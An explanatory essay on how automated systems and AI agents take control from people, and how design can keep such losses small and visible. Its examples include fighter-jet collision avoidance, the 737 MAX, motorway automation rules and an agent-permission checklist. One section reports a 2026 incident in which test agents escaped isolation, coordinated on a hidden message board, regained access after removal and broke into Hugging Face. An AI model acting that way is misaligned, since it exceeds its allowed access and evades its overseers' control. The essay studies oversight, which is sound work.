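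There is little evidence that small losses of control would grow into larger ones. In a 2020 wargame by RAND, a US research organisation, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A wargame can show how things could go wrong, but not how likely that is. There is no publicly known case of two automated weapons starting a battle by themselves. The nearest real case in this reference happened in 2003, when a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked a US aircraft and a human pilot decided to bomb the battery's radar in response. The incident did not escalate further.

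Fast automatic responses can also stop a failure from spreading. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) warn in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that a small fault in one system can spread to others that depend on it, especially through electricity and communications networks. But they would let machines balance the load on a power grid in milliseconds without human approval, because people are too slow to prevent a chain of electrical failures. They want this automation to have preset safety limits and a fallback. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often such automation stops a failure or starts one.

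AI agents add another connection, because one agent's output is often another's input. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of earlier research, concludes that errors can grow and become hard to trace as they pass from one agent to the next. An incident in the summer of 2026 provided some evidence that agents can build on one another's work quickly and that people may be slow to notice.

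### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* relays the date Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

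| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Begin leaving one another messages during training | |
| 26 May | Reach the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Continue using the message board | After an alert, staff link the activity to a test, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
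| 4–5 July | Cause an outage in an internal OpenAI service | Take the service offline and revoke the agents' access |
| 7–8 July | Regain internet access and set up a new message board | Restart the cybersecurity tests |
| 11 July | Enter Hugging Face's production systems | |
| 13 July | | Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Gain administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
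| 20 July | | OpenAI connects the two cases, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shuts down the main model and related versions |

The agents gained administrator access to several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours, according to Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI took nine days from the break-in to realise that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

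But speed explains only part of what happened. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the first observation came more than six weeks before it, which would have left time for many joint decisions. As at Überlingen, the people who could have stopped events lacked information that others had. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Its technical report accepts, with hindsight, that some early signs could have triggered an earlier response. Until 19 July, events resembled a passive loss of control more than a failure to react fast enough.

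The response to the outage also shows that a loss of control can be counted as reversed too soon. Staff removed the agents' access on 5 July, but agents had regained it by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. Staff had closed one route but had not stopped the behaviour that led agents to look for another.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' side of the events. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

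Repetition probably mattered here, since the large number of runs gave agents many chances to find a way out. Shared errors may have mattered too, because many of the agents were copies of the same model. The agents also influenced one another through the more than 70,000 messages and files they sent. The 700 therefore can't be treated as independent failures or as a clean measure of how often identical agents go wrong together.

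Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the records. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the evidence for when its staff noticed things comes mainly from the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing.

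### How people supervise agents

Outside laboratory tests, an agent's user is the person most likely to stop it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, many of them with Claude Code, a program that writes and runs software for its user. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

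Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that people stop approving each action but keep watching, which would move them from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

This is plausible, but the interruptions don't show that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to add technical context or correct something (32 percent of cases), while 17 percent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also have more to watch in a long turn. Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile of turn length nearly doubled in three months, to over 45 minutes.

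Later figures on approval are less reassuring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with those requests switched off. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent. Users do reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, though they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is unsafe.

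Anthropic also tested vigilance more directly. It hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, software that reviews commands without asking the user, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

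Using these rates in the earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of what human review achieves. If 1 in 10,000 commands is dangerous and an organisation's agents run 1,000 a day, then without review there is a 95 percent chance that at least one dangerous command gets through in 30 days. Reviewers like these testers reduce that chance to 93 percent, and the software reduces it to 28 percent.

A person would not add much as a backup to the software either. The software missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, although about 16 would be expected if their misses were independent of the software's. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people and software tend to miss the same things.

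Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Each tester also encountered only one dangerous command. Even so, individual approvals would be a strong safeguard only if real users caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did.

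### What a catastrophe would also need

Most of the partial losses described so far were limited, and people regained control. Drivers get their brakes back within seconds. None of the 1,987 brief price jumps that Henrichs and colleagues counted in 2014 and 2021 led to a market-wide trading halt. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Anthropic estimated in a February study that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public programming interface were irreversible, and that 73 percent involved a person in some way. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't check most of them by hand.

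An uncorrected error becomes a catastrophe only if it also reaches many people or systems, persists long enough to do great harm, and leaves no fallback state in which the machine can wait safely for a person. Someone who expects small losses to stay small can argue that this combination is very rare. The machine in the first example makes about 36 serious uncorrected errors a year. If each of the three conditions held independently in 1 percent of cases, a catastrophe would occur about once in 27,000 years.

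These figures are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that the conditions are independent. An error that spreads to many systems is harder to remove, and it may disable the systems people would fall back on. Suppose wide reach still has a 1 percent chance, but persistence and the lack of a fallback state each have a 50 percent chance once the error has spread. A catastrophe would then occur about once in 11 years. People may therefore agree about how often machines make mistakes but disagree about catastrophic risk, because they disagree about how closely these conditions go together.

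The Hugging Face incident is direct evidence about reach and persistence, because the agents got into more than one organisation's systems and regained internet access after people had removed it. But a fallback remained, because OpenAI could still stop the tests and lock away the models, although it didn't find and shut down the last related version until 29 July. The incident doesn't show that agents could prevent people from switching them off. Predicting a lasting catastrophe from it requires extrapolating to agents with more ability, more access or less competent operators. Predicting a financial collapse from brief price jumps, or a war from a wargame, requires even more extrapolation.

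The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If 1,987 independent events pass without a disaster, the true rate of disaster could still be as high as about 1 in 660 events, at 95 percent confidence. The market events came in clusters, so they are weaker evidence than 1,987 independent ones would be. Outsiders don't know how many comparable events have involved AI agents. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to search companies' training data for similar incidents, rerun the models involved and interview staff.

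## How design can keep the loss small and visible

Searching a company's records, as METR wants researchers to do, can reveal a loss of control that nobody noticed at the time, but it can't make that loss smaller. Designers who let a machine act by itself have to work separately on keeping the loss small and making it visible. A loss is small if the machine can affect only a few outcomes, for a short time, and people can undo the effects. It is visible if the people concerned know it is happening, or soon learn what the machine did and why.

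A loss of control can be small but hard to notice, or obvious but large. Dynamic brake support takes very little control from drivers, who may never notice that the machine did part of the braking. The failure caused by the faulty CrowdStrike update was obvious on millions of screens, but many organisations needed days to repair their computers.

### Measures for each aim

The simplest way to keep a loss small is to limit how many things a machine can change, how strongly and for how long. A designer of software that disconnects suspicious computers from a network can calculate the worst result of one false alarm by multiplying the number of computers it can disconnect by the time each can stay offline. If the software may disconnect only 5 computers, and must reconnect them after 30 minutes unless an analyst confirms the alarm, a false alarm causes at most 150 computer-minutes of downtime.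 Without either limit, a false alarm at midnight in a hospital with 200 computers could cause 96,000 computer-minutes of downtime by eight in the morning.

That calculation treats all computers as equally important. Automatic reconnection is also risky, because a computer that really is infected could spread the attack. A better fallback might be a restricted connection that lets staff read patient records but blocks everything else.

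A machine that acts as late as it safely can leaves the person more time to deal with the situation alone, and itself more time to collect data. One rule must also determine whose decision prevails in a conflict, and people must know it beforehand, as pilots have since the Überlingen collision. The machine should return control promptly once the danger has passed.

To make a loss visible, a designer can have the machine warn people before it acts, show clearly who is in control while it acts, explain afterwards what it did, and store time-stamped records. The designer can test whether this works by pausing a simulation just after the machine intervenes and asking the person to say who is in control, what the machine did and why. Endsley developed a test of this kind for situation awareness.

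### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Auto GCAS, the F-16 system introduced earlier, takes complete control of the aircraft, yet the loss for the pilot is small. The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death* explains that the system compares the aircraft's position, altitude, bank angle, speed, heading and weight with an onboard terrain map. The computer continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and acts when that path is about to come too close to the ground.

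A simplified dive over flat ground shows how late this can be. Suppose the aircraft is descending at an angle of 30 degrees and a speed *v* of 200 metres per second. A 5 g pull-up bends its path into a curve with a radius of about

*r* = *v*²/4*g* = 1,020 metres

because roughly 1 of the 5 g only offsets gravity. Levelling out takes *r*(1 − cos 30°), or 137 metres of height. If the aircraft first spends one second rolling its wings level, it loses another 100 metres. It therefore has to start recovering about 240 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. From 1,000 metres up, the pilot has about 7.6 seconds in which to act first. In a 60-degree dive the recovery takes about 680 metres of height, and from the same altitude the pilot has only 1.8 seconds. A fixed minimum altitude would therefore be too low for steep dives or needlessly high for shallow ones.

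Acting late also keeps the system from interfering with the pilot. Air Combat Command, which runs most of the US Air Force's fighter units, lists as a design rule that Auto GCAS should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so a system that pulled up too early would disrupt their training and attacks, and they would be tempted to switch it off.

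The reference article *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes a system that first warns the pilot, then takes over if the pilot does not respond. A conscious pilot who disagrees can override the recovery with a switch on the control stick. Control returns to the pilot when the aircraft is on a safe path and the pilot is aware of the situation.

If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft therefore recovers, which is the right default when the pilot may be unconscious. The F-16 also has a recovery system that the pilot has to activate. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) explains that this system helps pilots who realise they have lost track of which way is up and can still activate it. It does not help a pilot who has fainted or who does not realise that the aircraft is flying into the ground. The article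 describes the automatic system's fourth confirmed save, of a pilot who had lost consciousness.

*Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's maker, Lockheed Martin, reports that the system has made 12 saves, with 13 pilots surviving. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Neither page is dated, so the lower figures may be older. The laboratory also says that 75 percent of F-16 fatalities come from pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

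The saves are strong evidence that the system works, but they don't establish the 98 percent success rate. Even if it had succeeded in 12 attempts out of 12, its true success rate could be as low as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Measuring the rate would require counting the crashes it failed to prevent, and judging how much it disrupts pilots would require counting unnecessary pull-ups. The system can't avoid anything missing from its map, and it can't work without the aircraft's position. It also doesn't prevent collisions between aircraft. The Air Force has developed a separate system for that and plans to combine the two.

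Air Force Reserve Command reports that two F-16 pilots had learned in squadron briefings what the system does. A pilot who knows what to expect can immediately guess why the aircraft is rolling level and pulling up, even without reading anything.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could also move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's approval, but for a much less urgent purpose. The 737 MAX has large engines mounted far forward, which tend to push its nose up further when the nose is already high. The MCAS software countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

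At first Boeing limited MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic stabiliser control, quite tightly. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the original version could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. It activated only when both the g-force and the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, were high. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and no longer required a high g-force. It took the angle of attack from a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could activate it.

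The final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high on 29 October 2018. MCAS, an automatic system, pushed the nose down, and the captain used the electric trim switches on his control column to bring it back up. But MCAS reset whenever a pilot used those switches, and it pushed the nose down again if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released them. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

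MCAS had a limit on each movement of the stabiliser but not on the total. Suppose it moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time, within the limit, and the pilot reverses only 1.5 degrees. After four rounds the stabiliser is 4 degrees from where it started. On Flight 610 the captain's corrections had largely kept up with MCAS, but the first officer's were shorter, and the aircraft dived soon after he took over.

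Pilots had little chance of recognising this pattern, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals and training. The loss of control was partly visible, since they could see and hear the trim wheels turning beside them, but they couldn't tell which system was turning the wheels or why it kept starting again. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors might have helped, but it didn't work on this aircraft.

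Boeing relied on pilots to deal with a malfunction quickly. The House committee reports that federal guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains why the assumption failed. Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the stabiliser moving, but without the other effects of a bad sensor. On Flight 610, the same fault also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts about speed and altitude.

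Knowing about MCAS was not enough either, because an override is useful only if a person has the time and strength to carry it out. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots that they could turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two switches. An interim report by Ethiopia's accident investigators (2020) describes how the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used those switches in March 2019 but could not move the stabiliser with the hand wheel at high speed. The motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

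*Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) sets out the changes the FAA required before the aircraft could fly again. These changes made the possible loss of control much smaller. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can move the stabiliser only as far as pilots can counter by pulling back on the column. Pilots must also train for such failures in a simulator, which makes any remaining loss of control easier to recognise.

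### Handing a motorway car back to its driver

Auto GCAS returns control to a pilot in a safe climb, but an automated car usually has to return it in traffic, to someone who may be watching a film. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on motorways. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

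When the car needs its driver back, the regulation sets out this sequence:

| Time since the takeover request began | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car shows a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and switches off films and other distractions on its screens. It keeps driving. |
| 4 s at the latest | The request becomes more insistent and includes a vibration. |
| 10 s at the earliest | If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. |
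| At a standstill | The system turns itself off. The car stays where it is until a person moves it, and the system won't work again until the next engine start. |

After a severe failure, the car may start slowing down at once. Otherwise, the driver first gets ten seconds' warning. That is much longer than the average response time in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, but the slowest drivers took far longer than ten seconds. For those drivers, the slowdown matters more than the warning, because they can still take over while it is happening.

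Ten seconds is also far too long for dealing with an obstacle. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in that time, while its sensors need a range of only 150 metres. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 130 metres, which leaves about half a second before the car must start braking. The car therefore has to deal with obstacles by itself, including any that appear while it is waiting for its driver. A request for help is suitable only for things the car can handle a little longer or knows about in advance, such as its exit. It has to ask early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds, which at 130 km/h means at least 524 metres ahead, allowing for the full ten seconds of waiting and gentle braking.

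The car also has to monitor whether its driver can respond. It must have detected at least two signs of this in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. Otherwise it sounds a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep at 130 km/h could therefore travel for about a minute, and more than two kilometres, before the car stops. This is acceptable only if the car can drive safely alone for that long.

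The regulation limits when the driver can override the system, although its introduction says the driver can do so at any time. In the detailed provisions, the driver can override it by braking harder than the car or by turning the steering wheel firmly enough, and how firmly depends on whether the driver seems attentive. But the car may weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision, and it may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. These exceptions could prevent a sleepy driver from swerving into a lorry, but they could also stop an alert driver from avoiding something the sensors have missed.

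When the car ignores its driver's input, it must record this. The recorder also stores each time the system turns on or off, each takeover request and its cause, the start and end of emergency manoeuvres, and the software version. An investigator can usually tell from these entries who was in control and in what order things happened, but can tell less about how much time anyone had, because the entries give times in whole seconds. Two entries one second apart could be for events that were almost simultaneous or nearly two seconds apart. The 0.8 seconds between the warning and the braking in the earlier example is too short to measure this way.

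A fallback state can be the best one available and still be one that people should leave quickly. For example, the regulation requires a car to stop where the risk is lowest, but a car that can't change lanes by itself has to stop in its own lane, which is not very safe on a motorway.

### The driving rules adopted in 2026

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written by lawyers shortly before the vote, describes two texts with a shared technical basis. One is a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, including Japan, South Korea and EU members. The other is a template for countries such as the United States and China, which each decide whether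 to make it national law.

After the vote, the United Nations (2026) issued a legal notice on 30 July giving countries six months to object to the binding text, Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, around the end of January 2027.

The new rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation No. 157 does. Manufacturers have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They also have to monitor their cars on the road and report serious events. According to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), published on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative described this as a deliberate move away from strict pass/fail criteria. The approach suits cars that will differ greatly in where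 and how they drive, but it is harder for an outsider to check than a ten-second minimum. The official guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft in September, and GlobalAutoRegs expected a vote in March.

The new rules still include takeovers. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle security software company AUTOCRYPT, they distinguish systems that need a person to take over on request from systems that don't. The first kind has to check that the person is ready before passing control. If nobody responds, the car brings itself to a safe and controlled state. Inside Global Tech also mentions that a car may have to disable its manual controls while it drives itself, to prevent misuse. That would clearly let the car's decision prevail, which is the opposite of the rule in the introduction to Regulation No. 157.

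Investigators may also learn more from the recorder. A correction to the template, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) dates to April, requires the recorder to store images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a triggering event. These images could show whether a car braked for a real obstacle, which the older recorder can't show.

China published its own mandatory standard on the same day as the UN's notice. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, and that if the user fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes to reach a safer place to stop. This addresses the danger of stopping in a live lane. FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but regards them as the start of an evolving framework,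 not a definitive validation of the technology.

### General rules for AI systems

Car regulators can specify seconds and braking forces because they know what a car does, but rules for every kind of AI system have to be vaguer. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification that two international standards bodies published in 2024, covers controllability, which it defines as the possibility for a person or another outside agent to intervene in how an AI system works.

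It separates transferring control from using it. During a transfer, one controller gives up its access to the system's controls and another takes it over. The designer has to work out how much time and effort the transfer takes, plan for uncertainty during it, and make sure the new controller can observe the system's state. A transfer can go wrong if the old controller gives up control too early, which leaves nobody in control, or too late, when the two controllers may act against each other, as the pilot and autopilot did at Nagoya. Regulation No. 157 guards against giving up control too early by requiring the car to keep driving until the driver takes over or the car has stopped.

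The specification is voluntary, and it is more useful as a list of what to measure than as proof of safety. It sets no general time limit for a transfer of control, so a company could follow it and still give a supervisor two seconds to take over a system that takes a minute to understand.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which will be binding, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires such systems to keep logs automatically.

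These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain systems in hiring or critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act excludes purely military systems and leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own laws, so Article 14 would not directly govern any of the machines described so far in this section.

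Its stop button also depends on the system having a safe state to stop in. An office program can usually just halt, but an aircraft in flight or a program halfway through moving a company's customer records can't. The article requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, which should lead a careful provider to work out how much time overseers need. It doesn't specify an amount of time, and a provider who skips that step could end up with an overseer whose approval is only a formality.

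### Whether people notice who is in control

All these rules depend on people noticing and understanding what a machine shows them, but tests suggest that they often don't. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a simulator of the Boeing 747-400, the aircraft they flew for a living. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude far more than the display of what the autopilot was doing. They frequently failed to check the modes they had selected themselves or to notice when the automation changed mode.

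Drivers may see a signal without understanding it. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, showed 80 people videos of the instrument display in a car with partial automation. Half had received brief training on its symbols. Most people without training could not work out why the car had temporarily stopped keeping itself in lane. More of the trained people recognised that it had stopped, but they often couldn't explain why either. Watching a video is easier than driving, so people may well understand the display less on the road than they did in the study.

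Regulation No. 157 requires an indicator that drivers can notice in the corner of their eye, for example on the rim of the steering wheel, to avoid the problem of small symbols. It also requires takeover requests to include a sound or vibration, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that people respond faster to requests they can hear. But a takeover request is probably easier to notice than the fact that the car has quietly stopped doing something.

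*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when there is no signal at all. In a driving simulator, 24 people overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h with help from automated steering. In every automated run, the automation failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards the rider without warning. Some of these runs used haptic shared control. In the others, any push on the wheel above a small threshold gave the driver full control, and the automation gradually took it back once the driver had stopped pushing for more than a second.

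The harder driver and machine pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. In their comments, they said they felt less in control when the wheel resisted them or the car seemed to have a different goal, and more in control when gentle guidance matched their intentions. George and colleagues recommend making it easy to intervene, showing what the automation is going to do and making clear who has authority.

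The advice is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it, because neither design included the warnings or displays the researchers recommend. The participants were all between 23 and 36 and came from one university, and the researchers call the results preliminary. They had also told participants to expect dangerous errors, which ordinary drivers don't expect. And a driver could feel that a car understands them, and feel in agreement with it, without knowing that it is about to steer at a motorcyclist.

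### Records made too late and alerts made too often

A record made after an accident can't give anyone control over the accident. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that meaningful human control consists of understanding, the ability to intervene and traceable responsibility. A recorder provides only part of this. The record can even be unfair to the person involved. If a car hands control to its driver half a second before a crash, the record will correctly show that the driver was in control, which helps make the driver a moral crumple zone. A fair record should therefore also show when the driver could first have noticed the danger.

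A record of one event can still give people control over the next if it reaches someone who can act in time. On the evening before Flight 610, a different Lion Air crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, the crew turned off the stabiliser's motor and flew on to Jakarta. Indonesia's investigators found that the crew's entry in the maintenance log left out the shaking control column and the procedure they used. With a full account, mechanics would have had a much better chance of finding the fault, and the next crew might have known what to do.

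How much a record helps depends on how quickly people act on it. If people take ten days to read the records and correct the rule, they can expect one more error in the meantime from a group of machines that makes the same serious error once every ten days, but 30 more from a group that makes it three times a day. For fast systems that run in many copies, reviewing records every few months would do very little to keep the loss small.

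Warnings sent at the time have a different weakness, because people learn to ignore them. Hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions is a well-studied example. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of such alerts. Many overrides were reasonable, since a doctor may know that a patient has taken the flagged drugs together safely for years. But someone who rightly dismisses nine alerts in a row is likely to read the tenth less carefully. In Anthropic's test of coding agents, people likewise refused the dangerous command less often after many requests.

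Several alerts at once can also hide the one that matters. The NTSB concluded that the FAA should require aircraft to help pilots identify the main failure among many alerts and decide what to do first. On Flight 610, one bad sensor produced several warnings, and none of them referred to MCAS.

A designer can answer this objection by having the machine send fewer alerts and keep more records. The machine should interrupt someone only if that person can still change the outcome or has to do something about it afterwards. It can put everything else in a log or a daily summary. This makes some small losses less visible when they occur, which is acceptable if people can undo them and someone reads the log.

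### A checklist for an agent on live computer systems

Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage 200 live servers. The agent can install updates, restart programs and change settings at any hour, and one engineer is on call. The checklist below shows one possible design, with illustrative numbers.

| Aim | What to decide | A choice for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Small | How much can it change? | 5 servers at a time and 20 a day |
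| Small | What is the strongest thing it can do? | Restart a program or change a setting, but not delete data or alter its own permissions |
| Small | How long does a change last? | 15 minutes, unless independent tests pass or the engineer confirms it |
| Small | When may it act without asking? | Only if the harm from waiting for the engineer would probably exceed the harm from a mistake |
| Small | Whose decision prevails? | The engineer's, and the agent may not repeat a change that the engineer has undone |
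| Small | What is the fallback state? | The last settings that worked, with the agent able to read but not change anything |
| Small | How does control return? | One command stops every copy of the agent and lists its unfinished changes |
| Visible | Does it give a warning? | A message to the engineer before any change that users would notice, if there is time |
| Visible | Who is in control? | Each server shows whether the agent or a named person is changing it |
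| Visible | What does it explain afterwards? | What it changed, why, and how to undo it |
| Visible | What record remains? | Entries accurate to a thousandth of a second, in a log the agent can't edit |

Software outside the agent has to enforce these choices. An instruction in the agent's prompt would not be enough, as the deletion of the Replit database showed. Juniper's routers already have this kind of safeguard. An engineer can make a change that the router undoes after ten minutes unless someone confirms it. If a mistake cuts the engineer off from the router, the router undoes it without their help.

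With these limits, one bad change loses at most 75 server-minutes, if undoing it works. Without the daily limit, the agent could change 5 servers every 15 minutes and get through all 200 in ten hours. The ban on repeating a change is there because of MCAS, which kept doing what the pilots had just undone.

The company should also test how quickly its engineers notice the agent's mistakes. It could have the agent make a harmless but wrong change on a quiet night, then measure how long the engineer on call takes to see it, explain it and stop the agent. If that takes 40 minutes, the company is relying mostly on the 15-minute limit to contain mistakes, and any action without such a limit is riskier than it appears.

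Some actions can't be undone, such as sending customers an email or deleting the only copy of a file. For those, the agent should prepare the action and wait for a person who has time to examine it. If an emergency would leave nobody that much time, the company has to decide beforehand whether it would rather risk the agent acting wrongly or not acting at all.
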